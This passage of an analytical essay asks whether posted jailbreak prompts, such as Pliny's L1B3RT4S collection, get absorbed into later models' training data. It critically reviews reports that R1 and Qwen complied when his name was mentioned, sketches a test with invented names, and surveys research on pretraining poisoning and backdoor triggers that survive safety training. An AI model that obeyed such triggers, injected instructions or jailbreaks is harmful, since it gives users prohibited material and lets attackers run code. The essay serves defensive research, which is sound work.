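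The delay between posting a prompt and training a later model makes the prompt less likely to work. Jailbreaks can stop working within days, and a prompt written to exploit one model's weaknesses may not work on its successor. The developer can also use that time to collect the jailbreak for safety training. If a prompt appears after the pretraining data is complete, the model can't learn it as ordinary text, but the developer may still have time to use it as an example of what to refuse.

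### Whether removing jailbreaks would help

A developer worried about seeding could try to filter jailbreaks out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* offers encouraging evidence about filtering in general. O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, used for the final stage of training, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

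The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models scored no better than chance on one type of test of the removed knowledge and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Those results are about knowledge, which is different from a safety disposition. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The team also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently improve resistance to further training. They tentatively suggest that this is because precise facts come from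 a small number of documents, while a tendency such as trying to comply with harmful requests requires no precise facts. Seeing bad behaviour may also help a model learn to avoid it.

Pliny's name and divider are precise facts, so removing the documents that contain them from the training data should remove a model's ability to recognize them. Compliance with jailbreaks would be much harder to remove. A model trained without any jailbreaks could still learn from thousands of novels how to play a character, such as a retired librarian who gives away a book's ending.

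A later survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion about refusals. This is weak confirmation, since the two papers share their lead authors. The survey also notes that one attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, was ineffective even against dangerous knowledge, so the details of the method seem to matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more hopeful, stating that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as capabilities.

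The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because developers can add text as well as remove it. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding examples of well-behaved AI systems worked far better than only filtering out negative ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserted regular reflections about safety into pretraining data. Before any post-training, this reduced the success rate of attacks on a jailbreak test from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent in one version and 1.01 percent in another. These experiments suggest that a developer would gain more from adding good examples than from removing every copy of L1B3RT4S.

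Filtering might still make later refusal training more effective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse health questions. The filtered models learned to refuse substantially better than an unfiltered model did. Filtering only near the end of pretraining worked far worse than filtering throughout. But medicine is a body of knowledge, and it is unclear whether a model unfamiliar with jailbreaks would be easier or harder to train to refuse them. None of these experiments isolated jailbreak prompts, so any conclusion about seeding is an inference from related cases.

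Chance would complicate even a direct experiment. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models using 25 mixtures of pretraining data and measured how often each jailbreak worked on each model. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. Repeating pretraining on the same data from a different random start lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The best of 91 attack templates remained the best in only 27 percent of comparisons between such repeated runs. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, if one of Pliny's old prompts works on a new model, that model may never have trained on the prompt.

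## Reports that chatbots recognize jailbreakers' names and phrases

A chatbot may recognize a jailbreaker's name and still refuse the jailbreaker's prompts, or it may comply with them without recognizing anything. Suppose a reader called Agnes posted the retired-librarian prompt online under her name. The publisher's next chatbot might name the murderer without recognizing her name or the prompt, because almost any story about librarians would work on it.

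A chatbot with weak refusals might comply with a prompt no matter whose name is in it, so compliance with a prompt that mentions a jailbreaker doesn't show that the chatbot learned the jailbreaker's text in training.

### DeepSeek R1

The most detailed report concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In their post of 6 February, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator wrote that someone had given R1 a one-sentence prompt that mentioned Pliny's handle. The prompt told the model to look into what he says about freeing AI models, then free itself and answer in a way that made the result obvious. R1 reportedly dropped its usual refusals. According to the post, the prompt needed no live internet connection and worked "solely" because DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

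The post gives the prompt and links to Figueroa's posts on X, but it does not quote R1's answer or mention how many people tried the prompt, how often it failed, or how anyone checked that the search tool was off. As confirmation, Figueroa cites his own earlier post, which called the case data poisoning.

A bigger problem is that the user had asked for exactly the behaviour that R1 then showed. Someone who had never heard of Pliny could work out from the prompt that he frees AI models and that the user wants this model to act like one of them. Similarly, if the detective-novel chatbot were told to behave as chatbots do for the great Barnaby Quill, who gets every ending out of them, it may well name the murderer, although Barnaby Quill does not exist. The post doesn't mention testing R1 with an invented name. The user also asked the model to demonstrate its freedom, which it could do by swearing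 or boasting. That would be weaker evidence of a jailbreak than an answer to a specific request that R1 normally refused.

R1 also misbehaved without a special phrase. The security firm EnkryptAI tested it alongside OpenAI's o1 and other models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities*, the firm found that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output and four times more vulnerable to generating insecure code. These ratios don't measure how often R1 would have complied with the same sentence without Pliny's name, but they make it plausible that it often would have.

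Researchers at Cisco offered a different explanation for R1's weakness. They suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, which included training on the output of larger models, might have weakened its guardrails. ITPro cautioned that no direct evidence linked those methods to R1's poor results in Cisco's tests. The same caution applies to the claim about Pliny's repository. ITPro also reported that the security company Wallarm had jailbroken R1 and extracted details about the models DeepSeek used to train it. Such details are hard to trust because a model can generate false statements about its own training. For the same reason, output from R1 saying that it had learned from L1B3RT4S would have been weak evidence that it had.

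The post is also unclear about which text DeepSeek supposedly collected. Some passages refer to Pliny's repository and others to the prompt itself, which Figueroa imagines a researcher hiding in a forum post or a piece of code until someone's data-gathering software picks it up. But the prompt reads like something a user made up in January 2025, since it refers to Pliny in the third person and to other models he had already freed. The post shows no earlier copy of it.

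### Romano's forecast and the dates

Dominick Romano's forecast makes the story sound more convincing than it is. In a conversation in late July 2024, he said that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models, and Figueroa announced the R1 case almost exactly six months later, on 29 January 2025. But the relevant period is the time between Pliny's text going online and the release of a model trained on it, not the time between Romano's forecast and Figueroa's announcement. VentureBeat reported that Pliny had posted a prompt on X by 13 May 2024, about eight months before R1's release, and the prompt already included his name.

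Romano's six-month forecast was also easy to fulfil. Figueroa explains that companies may update their training data every quarter, every six months or once a year. Many companies release models, so one of them was likely to release something soon after almost any date Romano chose. Figueroa wrote down the forecast after the event and cites no recording of the conversation, so it is hard to know how precise the forecast was.

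The claim would be false if the L1B3RT4S repository had gone online after DeepSeek finished gathering text, but the post gives neither date. DeepSeek built R1 on a pretrained model it had released in December 2024, so anything R1 learned in pretraining was online before then. Pliny's name had been public for about seven months by then. R1 could therefore have learned from his posts, and perhaps from the repository, but nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the training data.

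R1 may well have learned who Pliny was from its training data, because he had given interviews and his name appeared in text that other people copied. It is doubtful, though, that this information caused R1 to comply.

Later writing on data poisoning gives little sign that experts consider the case settled. In October 2025 Vasilios Mavroudis, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Nolan that he worried about a model that drops its safety training when it detects a certain sequence of words. Figueroa thought R1 had done roughly this eight months earlier, but Mavroudis described it as something bad actors could do. A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, and R1 is not among them. The standard for inclusion cannot have been very strict, because one of the four is a research study on doses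 of the blood thinner warfarin, but a short list may omit a case for many reasons.

### Qwen 2.5-Max and the search tool

Pliny's claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max dates from about the same week as the R1 report. The Stack quoted Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at the security company Cato Networks, on the attack. He said that a phrase in Pliny's 11-word prompt led the search tool to Pliny's GitHub repository, and that the material there bypassed Qwen's refusals. He classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through a page it reads while answering. He added that it could easily become data poisoning "if the model itself learned from those GitHub repos."

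Qwen could have done all of this without any prior information about Pliny. He would have had good reason to boast that a leading model had learned his work in training, but he credited the search tool, which makes the search explanation more believable. Repeating the 11 words with search switched off would have been an easy check, but The Stack doesn't mention anyone trying it.

The Qwen case also weakens the R1 report. Some commenters told Pliny they had done the same thing with other models. The prompt in the R1 report likewise starts by telling the model to look Pliny up, so it may have been one of these attempts, although this isn't stated in either account. If similar prompts worked on several companies' models within days, the simplest explanation is that the models all found the same web page, rather than that every company had trained on the repository. The claim about R1 therefore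 depends heavily on whether the model was really offline, and the post gives no details about that.

Kevin Breen, of Immersive Labs, told The Stack that it would be incredibly difficult for an attacker to break into the training data for Google's Gemini or OpenAI's models, and he thought it much easier to poison the outside sources that a model consults. This fits the Qwen case, in which Pliny needed only a public page and a model that could search. Breen's comparison doesn't rule out seeding, because seeding requires no break-in.

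### The divider in WhatsApp messages

Pliny described a third kind of evidence, in which a chatbot produces a jailbreaker's name or phrase although nobody has mentioned it or asked the chatbot to behave differently. The wording of the request can't explain such output. In December 2025 Pliny told Latent Space that his divider had shown up in WhatsApp messages that had nothing to do with his prompts.

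If this happened as Pliny described, it is better evidence of absorption than the R1 report. The divider is a peculiar string of symbols containing his name, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. But he gave no date or example, and no original record of such a message is known.

He did not make clear whether a chatbot wrote the messages. Meta offers an AI assistant inside WhatsApp, which at the time ran on the company's Llama models. If that assistant produced the divider, the story is evidence about Llama. But people also paste messages from other chatbots into WhatsApp. Someone who likes Pliny's prompts may have saved one in a chatbot's permanent instructions, which could lead the chatbot to add the divider to unrelated messages. A friend may also have added it as a joke.

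A convincing record would show the whole conversation, held on an account with no saved instructions and with search switched off. It would help if strangers could get the same result.

Even then, the model might not have trained on L1B3RT4S itself. Developers often check whether a text was in their training data by looking for overlapping passages. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, the GPT-4 developers looked for 50 matching characters and the Llama 3 developers for eight matching tokens. The paper warns that a model may complete a text word for word even when such a check finds no match in its training data. Slightly altered copies of Pliny's divider could therefore teach a model to write it even if the developer had removed the original repository.

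And a stray signature in a message about dinner, however odd, would still not be compliance.

### Claims about newer models

*Your LLMs Were Backdoored Years Ago*, a post on remyhax.xyz, makes the broadest claim, that mentioning Pliny or L1B3RT4S is now most of what it takes to jailbreak newer models. The blogger argues that as the name spreads across the internet, it appears more often in training data, so each generation of models recognizes it better. He doesn't specify which models he means and reports no test. Pliny is only an illustration in the post, which is mainly about invisible watermarks in academic publications.

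Pliny himself did not claim that his name had any effect when Leo Laporte, the host of a technology podcast, raised the possibility in December 2025. Laporte was looking at one of Pliny's prompts for a DeepSeek model and noticed that it contained a declaration of love for Pliny. According to TWiT's machine-made *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Laporte wondered aloud whether this contributed to the jailbreak and asked Pliny whether he knew what worked and why. Pliny replied that the process was very intuitive, and later agreed that it involved a lot of trial and error.

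He did say in the same interview that many of his techniques still worked a year after he published them. Sometimes an old template with a couple of words changed would work on a new model from a company whose models he had never touched. The new model may simply have had the same weakness as earlier ones, so this doesn't necessarily show absorption.

Reports about two models released in the summer of 2026 also don't support the idea that Pliny's name is enough. Bansal's *Pliny the Liberator Claims Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak via Multi-Agent Prompting* attributed the Fable 5 claim to a method that uses several AI agents. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) thought that Pliny had needed his "entire toolbox of tricks". That is one reader's impression, and Anthropic disputed the jailbreak claim. But if mentioning Pliny had been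 the main reason the jailbreak worked, such an elaborate method would have been unnecessary.

The other model was Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July 2026. Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* reported that within hours Pliny claimed to have bypassed the model's safety controls with a prompt-based method, and that he published screenshots of what appeared to be prohibited material in several high-risk categories. Such screenshots can support a claim that the model complied, but they can't show why it did. Penligent doesn't report Pliny claiming that Grok recognized his name.

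### Training that makes the prompts less effective

Several of Pliny's remarks suggest that training on his prompts makes them less effective. He said that Anthropic had trained against the old template he adapted for its public jailbreak challenge. On Laporte's podcast, he said that some companies had created large amounts of synthetic training data from his prompts and the answers they produced. Their models had become "a little harder to one-shot", meaning that he could no longer easily break them with a single message. He said he could still get through with some changes and a few more steps in the conversation.

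These remarks deserve more trust than Pliny's boasts, because he advertises his ability to break every model and gains little by admitting that some have become harder. They are still impressions, since the companies made many other changes between models, including new classifiers that check prompts and answers, and he can't see from outside which change made the models harder to break. He also enjoys thinking that companies need his work. Asked whether they try to stop him, he said that companies had banned him a few times but that most now saw his jailbreaks as free data.

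*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the defence that the challenge tested, cites Pliny's L1B3RT4S collection, which is independent evidence that the company's researchers knew about it. The paper also cites the study of DAN and other jailbreaks by Shen and colleagues. The L1B3RT4S citation doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Claude on the repository, but it makes Pliny's account more plausible, because the company is unlikely to have overlooked a source that its own researchers cited.

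In July 2026 Pliny made a similar remark about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He said that its reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer, steers away from familiar jailbreaks. If he is right, the model recognizes a kind of prompt and becomes less likely to comply with it. Published examples would show whether the reasoning mentions Pliny, refers to jailbreaks in general or only objects to the request, each of which would suggest something different about what the model had learned.

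Models are therefore more likely to recognize a seeder's new prompt as a jailbreak if it closely resembles the prompts that made the seeder famous. Pliny changes his old templates before reusing them, as one would expect if the familiar wording had become a disadvantage.

### A test that would decide between the explanations

The reports leave open four main explanations for why a model might comply with or refuse a prompt that mentions Pliny. The model may respond to the request to act freed, whoever's name is in it. It may have learned something in training that makes Pliny's name in particular effective. A search tool may fetch his prompts. Or safety training may have taught the model to treat his name as a warning sign.

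A fairly simple experiment could tell these apart. Testers would choose 200 requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, then add a sentence telling it to act like the models that a certain person has freed. Half of the trials would use Pliny's name and the other half an invented one. The invented name should resemble the real one, perhaps a different Roman author with a grand title, because every model's training data includes encyclopedia entries on the ancient Pliny. The testers would run both versions of each request, first with the search tool off and then with it on.

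The compliance rates below are invented to illustrate what each explanation predicts, in percent.

| Explanation | Invented name, search off | Real name, search off | Invented name, search on | Real name, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request to act freed | 60 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Something learned about the real name | 20 | 55 | 20 | 56 |
| A page the model finds by searching | 20 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
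| Training to refuse Pliny's prompts | 40 | 15 | 40 | 16 |

The R1 report provides at most one success with the real name and search off. In this illustration, the success rate in that condition would be 61 percent under the first explanation and 55 percent under the second, so one success gives almost no reason to prefer either. With the invented name, the rates would be 60 and 20 percent, and a few dozen trials would make the difference obvious. Neither Figueroa nor Pliny had a comparison with an invented name.

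The number of requests determines how small a difference the test can detect. If two compliance rates are *p* and *q*, each measured on *n* requests, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it varies by chance) is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. For rates of 55 and 20 percent on 200 requests each, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. The 35-point difference is almost eight times as large, so it can't reasonably be due to chance. A one-point difference, as in the first row, is well within the range that chance would produce.

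The testers would need more than one invented name, because a model may respond better to some names than to others. With 20, they could see how much the rate varies from name to name. If the invented names produced rates between 12 and 30 percent and Pliny's produced 55 percent, his name would stand out. They should also test several models, since Chang and colleagues found that even models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses.

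Even a strong effect of the real name would not show that a model had absorbed Pliny's prompts, because it might have learned from newspaper stories that Pliny's models answer everything and acted accordingly. The testers could check this by adding a short description of the invented jailbreaker that contains only what a newspaper would report about Pliny. If the compliance rate then rose from 20 to about 55 percent, those few facts would be enough to produce the effect, and his prompts might have played no part. If it stayed near 20 percent, the model had probably learned something about Pliny that the description left out.

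Testing the pretrained model, before any safety training, could help show where the knowledge came from. The testers could give it the first half of Pliny's divider and see how often it writes the second half correctly, then do the same with dividers that have the same symbols in a different order. If it completed the real divider in 40 percent of trials and almost never completed the others, that would show that the divider, or something very close to it, was in the pretraining data. Measuring compliance would be pointless because the model has not learned to refuse and might continue 90 percent of the requests with either name.

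The testers could then compare this with the finished model. Suppose the pretrained model completes the divider, and the finished one complies 55 percent of the time when the prompt names Pliny and 20 percent when it uses an invented name. A seeder would hope for this result, although the testers would still need the newspaper comparison. If the rates are 15 and 40 percent instead, the model absorbed his text and later learned to refuse more often when it sees his name. If the pretrained model can't complete the divider but the finished one recognizes it, the finished model probably learned it in post-training, perhaps from a collection of jailbreaks.

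The people grading the answers should not know which name the prompt contained. They should count an answer only if it provides what was requested, even if the model swears or announces that it is free. Pliny told Laporte that he usually checks a jailbreak by asking for a drug recipe, because he can quickly see whether the answer is real. Automated grading also needs checking. Pliny complained to Latent Space that the AI judge in Anthropic's challenge had accepted many bad answers and rejected many good ones.

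A smaller experiment could start with the 149 prompts that Failure First extracted from his collection. Researchers could run each prompt as published, then again with an invented name in place of his, to see whether the signature helps the jailbreak work.

Outsiders could do all of this with R1 today. DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and the pretrained model it came from, so testers could run them on a computer with no network connection and be certain no search took place. They could not do this with Claude or GPT models because the developers keep the weights private. Pliny told Laporte that even a well-known researcher has great difficulty getting access to versions without guardrails or to the pretrained models.

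## Whether a planted trigger survives safety training

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model learned from, so the best evidence about seeding comes from researchers who trained their own models and planted unusual text in the data. Most of them study backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when a trigger, usually a word or phrase, is present. If DeepSeek's R1 dropped its refusals because training had taught it to do so when Pliny was mentioned, his name would be a trigger and the compliance a backdoor.

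### How a model learns a backdoor

Ordinary next-token prediction is enough to create a trigger. Suppose the publisher of detective novels trains a model on a million documents, and 300 of them contain the phrase "marzipan barometer", followed each time by a paragraph in Dutch. Each occurrence makes the model slightly more likely to continue the phrase in Dutch. The other 999,700 documents don't contain the phrase, so they do little to reverse the change. After training, the model may switch to Dutch whenever it reads the phrase and write English the rest of the time.

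The same 300 documents would have very little effect if the trigger were "good morning", because thousands of other documents contain that phrase and continue in English. A rare phrase such as Pliny's divider also makes a backdoor hard to find, because people testing the chatbot are unlikely to type it.

Post-training might still remove the backdoor, though only an experiment can show whether it does. The sample conversations don't contain the phrase, but training on them changes the same weights, and after thousands of answers in English the model may stop switching languages when it sees the phrase.

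### Four planted behaviours

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied how text planted in pretraining data affects a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The planted documents, written as conversations between a user and an assistant, made up 0.1 percent of the data, or about 100 million tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on sample conversations that included safe replies to harmful requests, and then on pairs of better and worse replies.

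They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models.

| Goal | Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100 percent of replies |
| Context extraction | Repeating the text the model has been given, which may be private | Yes | Persisted |
| Belief manipulation | Favouring one product, or a chosen falsehood | No | Persisted |
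| Jailbreaking | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |

Models with the gibberish backdoor also wrote as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent. In models with more than a billion parameters, the context-extraction trigger revealed more of the hidden text than a hand-written attack did in clean models. Belief manipulation needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked the relevant question. One of its falsehoods was that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The test for belief manipulation was fairly lenient, because the researchers checked only which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability and did not require it to write the false one.

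Of the four goals tested, jailbreaking is the closest to what a seeder might want. Each planted document showed a harmful request, then the trigger, then a harmful answer. After post-training, the researchers added the trigger to new harmful requests and had a separate classifier judge the replies. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, and concluded that conventional safety training had overwritten the backdoor. Later papers sometimes miss this result. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), for example, cites Zhang's study when it lists jailbreaking among the planted behaviours that can survive post-training, although jailbreaking was the only one of the four goals that failed.

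The trigger still had an effect. When it was present, the poisoned models' replies to harmful requests often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. The models had trained on only about 5 percent of the data used for the open models they were based on, and the largest averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for its fully trained counterpart.

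This explanation is plausible. The gibberish backdoor survived even though post-training teaches a model to answer ordinary questions sensibly, so training in the opposite behaviour doesn't by itself explain why jailbreaking failed. Gibberish and repetition are simple behaviours, but compliance requires a different coherent answer to every request, and a trigger can do little to elicit such answers from a model that can barely write them. A more capable model might therefore have kept the jailbreak backdoor, as the researchers acknowledge.

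They also tried smaller amounts of poison, down to 0.0001 percent of the data, but only for the gibberish attack, which was their most effective. That attack worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and it clearly persisted at 0.001 percent. These results don't apply to jailbreaking, which had already failed at 0.1 percent.

### A number of documents instead of a share

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, bigger datasets offer some protection. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 15 billion tokens, far more than any jailbreaker will write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained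 on much more clean text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of about 22.

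The likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The researchers also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates on the poison. Training updates the weights after each batch of documents, and packing many poisoned documents into one batch made each less effective.

In another experiment, the researchers resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. When the researchers then trained the model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. The effect of a phrase that appears early in pretraining may therefore fade before pretraining ends.

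Producing gibberish or German is unrelated to safety, and Souly and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests only during fine-tuning, which is further training on a selected set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful questions that ended with a trigger and had harmful answers, and on an equal number that had no trigger and were refused. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But a person who posts prompts on GitHub cannot put question-and-answer pairs into a company's fine-tuning set.

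The figure of 250 web pages comes from the gibberish experiment and the jailbreak from the fine-tuning one, so the study does not show that 250 pages can jailbreak any chatbot. The researchers also say they did not assess whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author, told the press he was worried about phrases that switch off safety training, but that worry goes beyond what the pretraining experiments found.

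Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested how later training affects a compliance backdoor. They planted a backdoor in each of four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while training them on sample conversations. The training set included 4,500 refusals, and poisoning 2 percent of them (90 examples) was enough to make the models give harmful answers to more than 90 percent of test prompts containing the trigger. Further training on clean data about which replies people prefer then cut that rate to almost zero.

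Sanderson and colleagues conclude, however, that the clean training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, also poisoning up to 1 percent of the preference data brought the rate to nearly 100 percent, even when only 0.5 percent of the refusals were poisoned. To exploit this, a seeder would have to influence the preference data too, where the developer decides which reply counts as better.

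However, safety training doesn't remove every backdoor. In the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which both Zhang's and Souly's teams discuss, backdoors survived safety training, more often in larger models. But Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which a member of the public can't do.

### Harmless triggers in trillions of tokens

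Commercial models train on far more text than any of these experiments used. Zhang's team suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and see what happens to them. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the French research institute Inria that did this. The team trained the Gaperon family of open French-English models, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two triggers of three Latin words each, one that switches the model from English to French and one that switches it from English to German.

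Each trigger appeared in 25,600 samples, each used once in training. On 1,000 new web documents, the French trigger worked 91.2 percent of the time in the smallest model, 98.9 percent in the middle one and 99.3 percent in the largest. The German trigger worked almost as often. A rare phrase can therefore create a reliable backdoor even among trillions of tokens of other text.

But the Gaperon result doesn't show that Souly's 250 samples would be enough at this scale, because it used 25,600, about a hundred times as many. Godey and colleagues also give no separate figures for the versions they fine-tuned as assistants, so it is unclear how much of the effect post-training would remove.

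Because the Gaperon models are public, other researchers have examined their internals. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers use parts of the model that already handle the target language, rather than a separate hidden mechanism. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Simple detectors trained to tell which language the model was about to use did not pick up the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so a defence that checks for French there would miss it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguish text with the trigger from text without it almost perfectly, but these features do not necessarily cause the language switch.

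If compliance triggers worked in the same way, a planted phrase would only need to elicit dangerous knowledge the model already had from pretraining, as an ordinary jailbreak does. This is speculation, since *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* cautions that triggers for harmful output may work quite differently.

### A backdoor that survived

The strongest evidence that a pretraining backdoor can reach a finished product is from October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer to run. The post-training was clean and included safety examples. The planted behaviour was a single fixed command that would download and run an attacker's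 program. (Their paper credits Souly's team with having already shown that such backdoors survive post-training, which is the question Souly's team said it had left untested.)

Hu's team compared two triggers, a rare string of punctuation marks and ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name. They also compared two kinds of poison. Some models trained on dialogues in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others trained on documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that stated in plain prose that the trigger called for the command. The next table gives the results for the largest model after all post-training, with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts.

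| Kind of poison | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Plain statements | 10.5 | 92.7 |

The attack counts as successful if any of 32 attempts works, which makes it look stronger than a single try would, but the effect is real. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and unpoisoned models never wrote it. The file-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poison, so a trigger need not match its training examples exactly. A jailbreaker's name might also work as a trigger when it is surrounded by other people's words.

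The attack became stronger as models got larger. For plain statements and file paths, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Zhang's failure to plant a jailbreak in small models is therefore limited evidence about larger ones.

The result also may not apply directly to jailbreak prompts. The poison at 0.1 percent amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model still wrote the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, but this effect is weak and was measured in one training run. The agent also only had to memorize one command, and the clean post-training did not train against it. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorized string would last as well. Complying with harmful requests is such a behaviour, and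 safety training works directly against it.

### One repository measured both ways

An invented repository shows how much depends on whether the share or the number of documents matters. Suppose it contains 50 prompt files, with an average length of 2,000 tokens, and that 19 complete copies exist on other accounts and websites. Together they make 1,000 documents and 2 million tokens. If all of them entered a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, their share would be

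2,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000013 percent.

| Result used for comparison | Equivalent in a 15-trillion-token corpus | Repository and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: three goals persisted at 0.1 percent, but jailbreaking did not | 15 billion tokens | 7,500 times too small |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish persisted at 0.001 percent | 150 million tokens | 75 times too small |
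| Souly and colleagues: gibberish learned in pretraining from 250 documents | 250 documents | Four times as many as needed |

The repository is a negligible share of the imaginary corpus, but it has more than enough documents to plant a trigger if their number matters more than their share. Souly's experiments give good reason to think it does, at least for simple behaviours, although their largest training set had 260 billion tokens and this corpus is almost 60 times larger.

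However, the relevant number is how many documents remain after the developer cleans the data. If deduplication removes all 19 copies of each document, 50 documents remain, half the number that failed in Souly's experiments. If the copies differ enough to escape deduplication but only one document in fifteen survives the other filters, about 67 remain. (Reflection AI kept roughly that proportion of the tokens in its general English text, although its figure includes near-duplicates.) Training twice on the same 50 documents would not be equivalent to training once on 100 different ones.

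*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier poisoning research for ignoring this cleaning. It presents a method for estimating how much planted text survives the cleaning, and concludes that such text could enter training data through public discussion areas on other people's websites. Admirers who quote a jailbreaker there could also get his text into the data.

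Even 1,000 surviving files would be comparable to Souly's documents only if they all paired the same trigger with the same behaviour, but a collection aimed at many companies' models contains many different prompts. A signature or divider could be the shared trigger, but a backdoor also needs a behaviour that regularly follows it.

### Requests without answers

In the jailbreaking experiments by Zhang's and Souly's teams, the poisoned examples showed the model complying after the trigger. Collections of jailbreak prompts tend to leave out the model's reply, which is the biggest difference between seeding and these experiments.

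Take a document that consists of a request *x*, a trigger *t* and an answer *y*. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for this document is

−log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*t* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*).

Here *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer given the request and the trigger. If that probability is 1 in 100, the last term is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Training reduces this term by making the answer more probable, which ties compliance to the trigger. A file that contains only the prompt has no last term, so training on it doesn't directly make the answer more likely.

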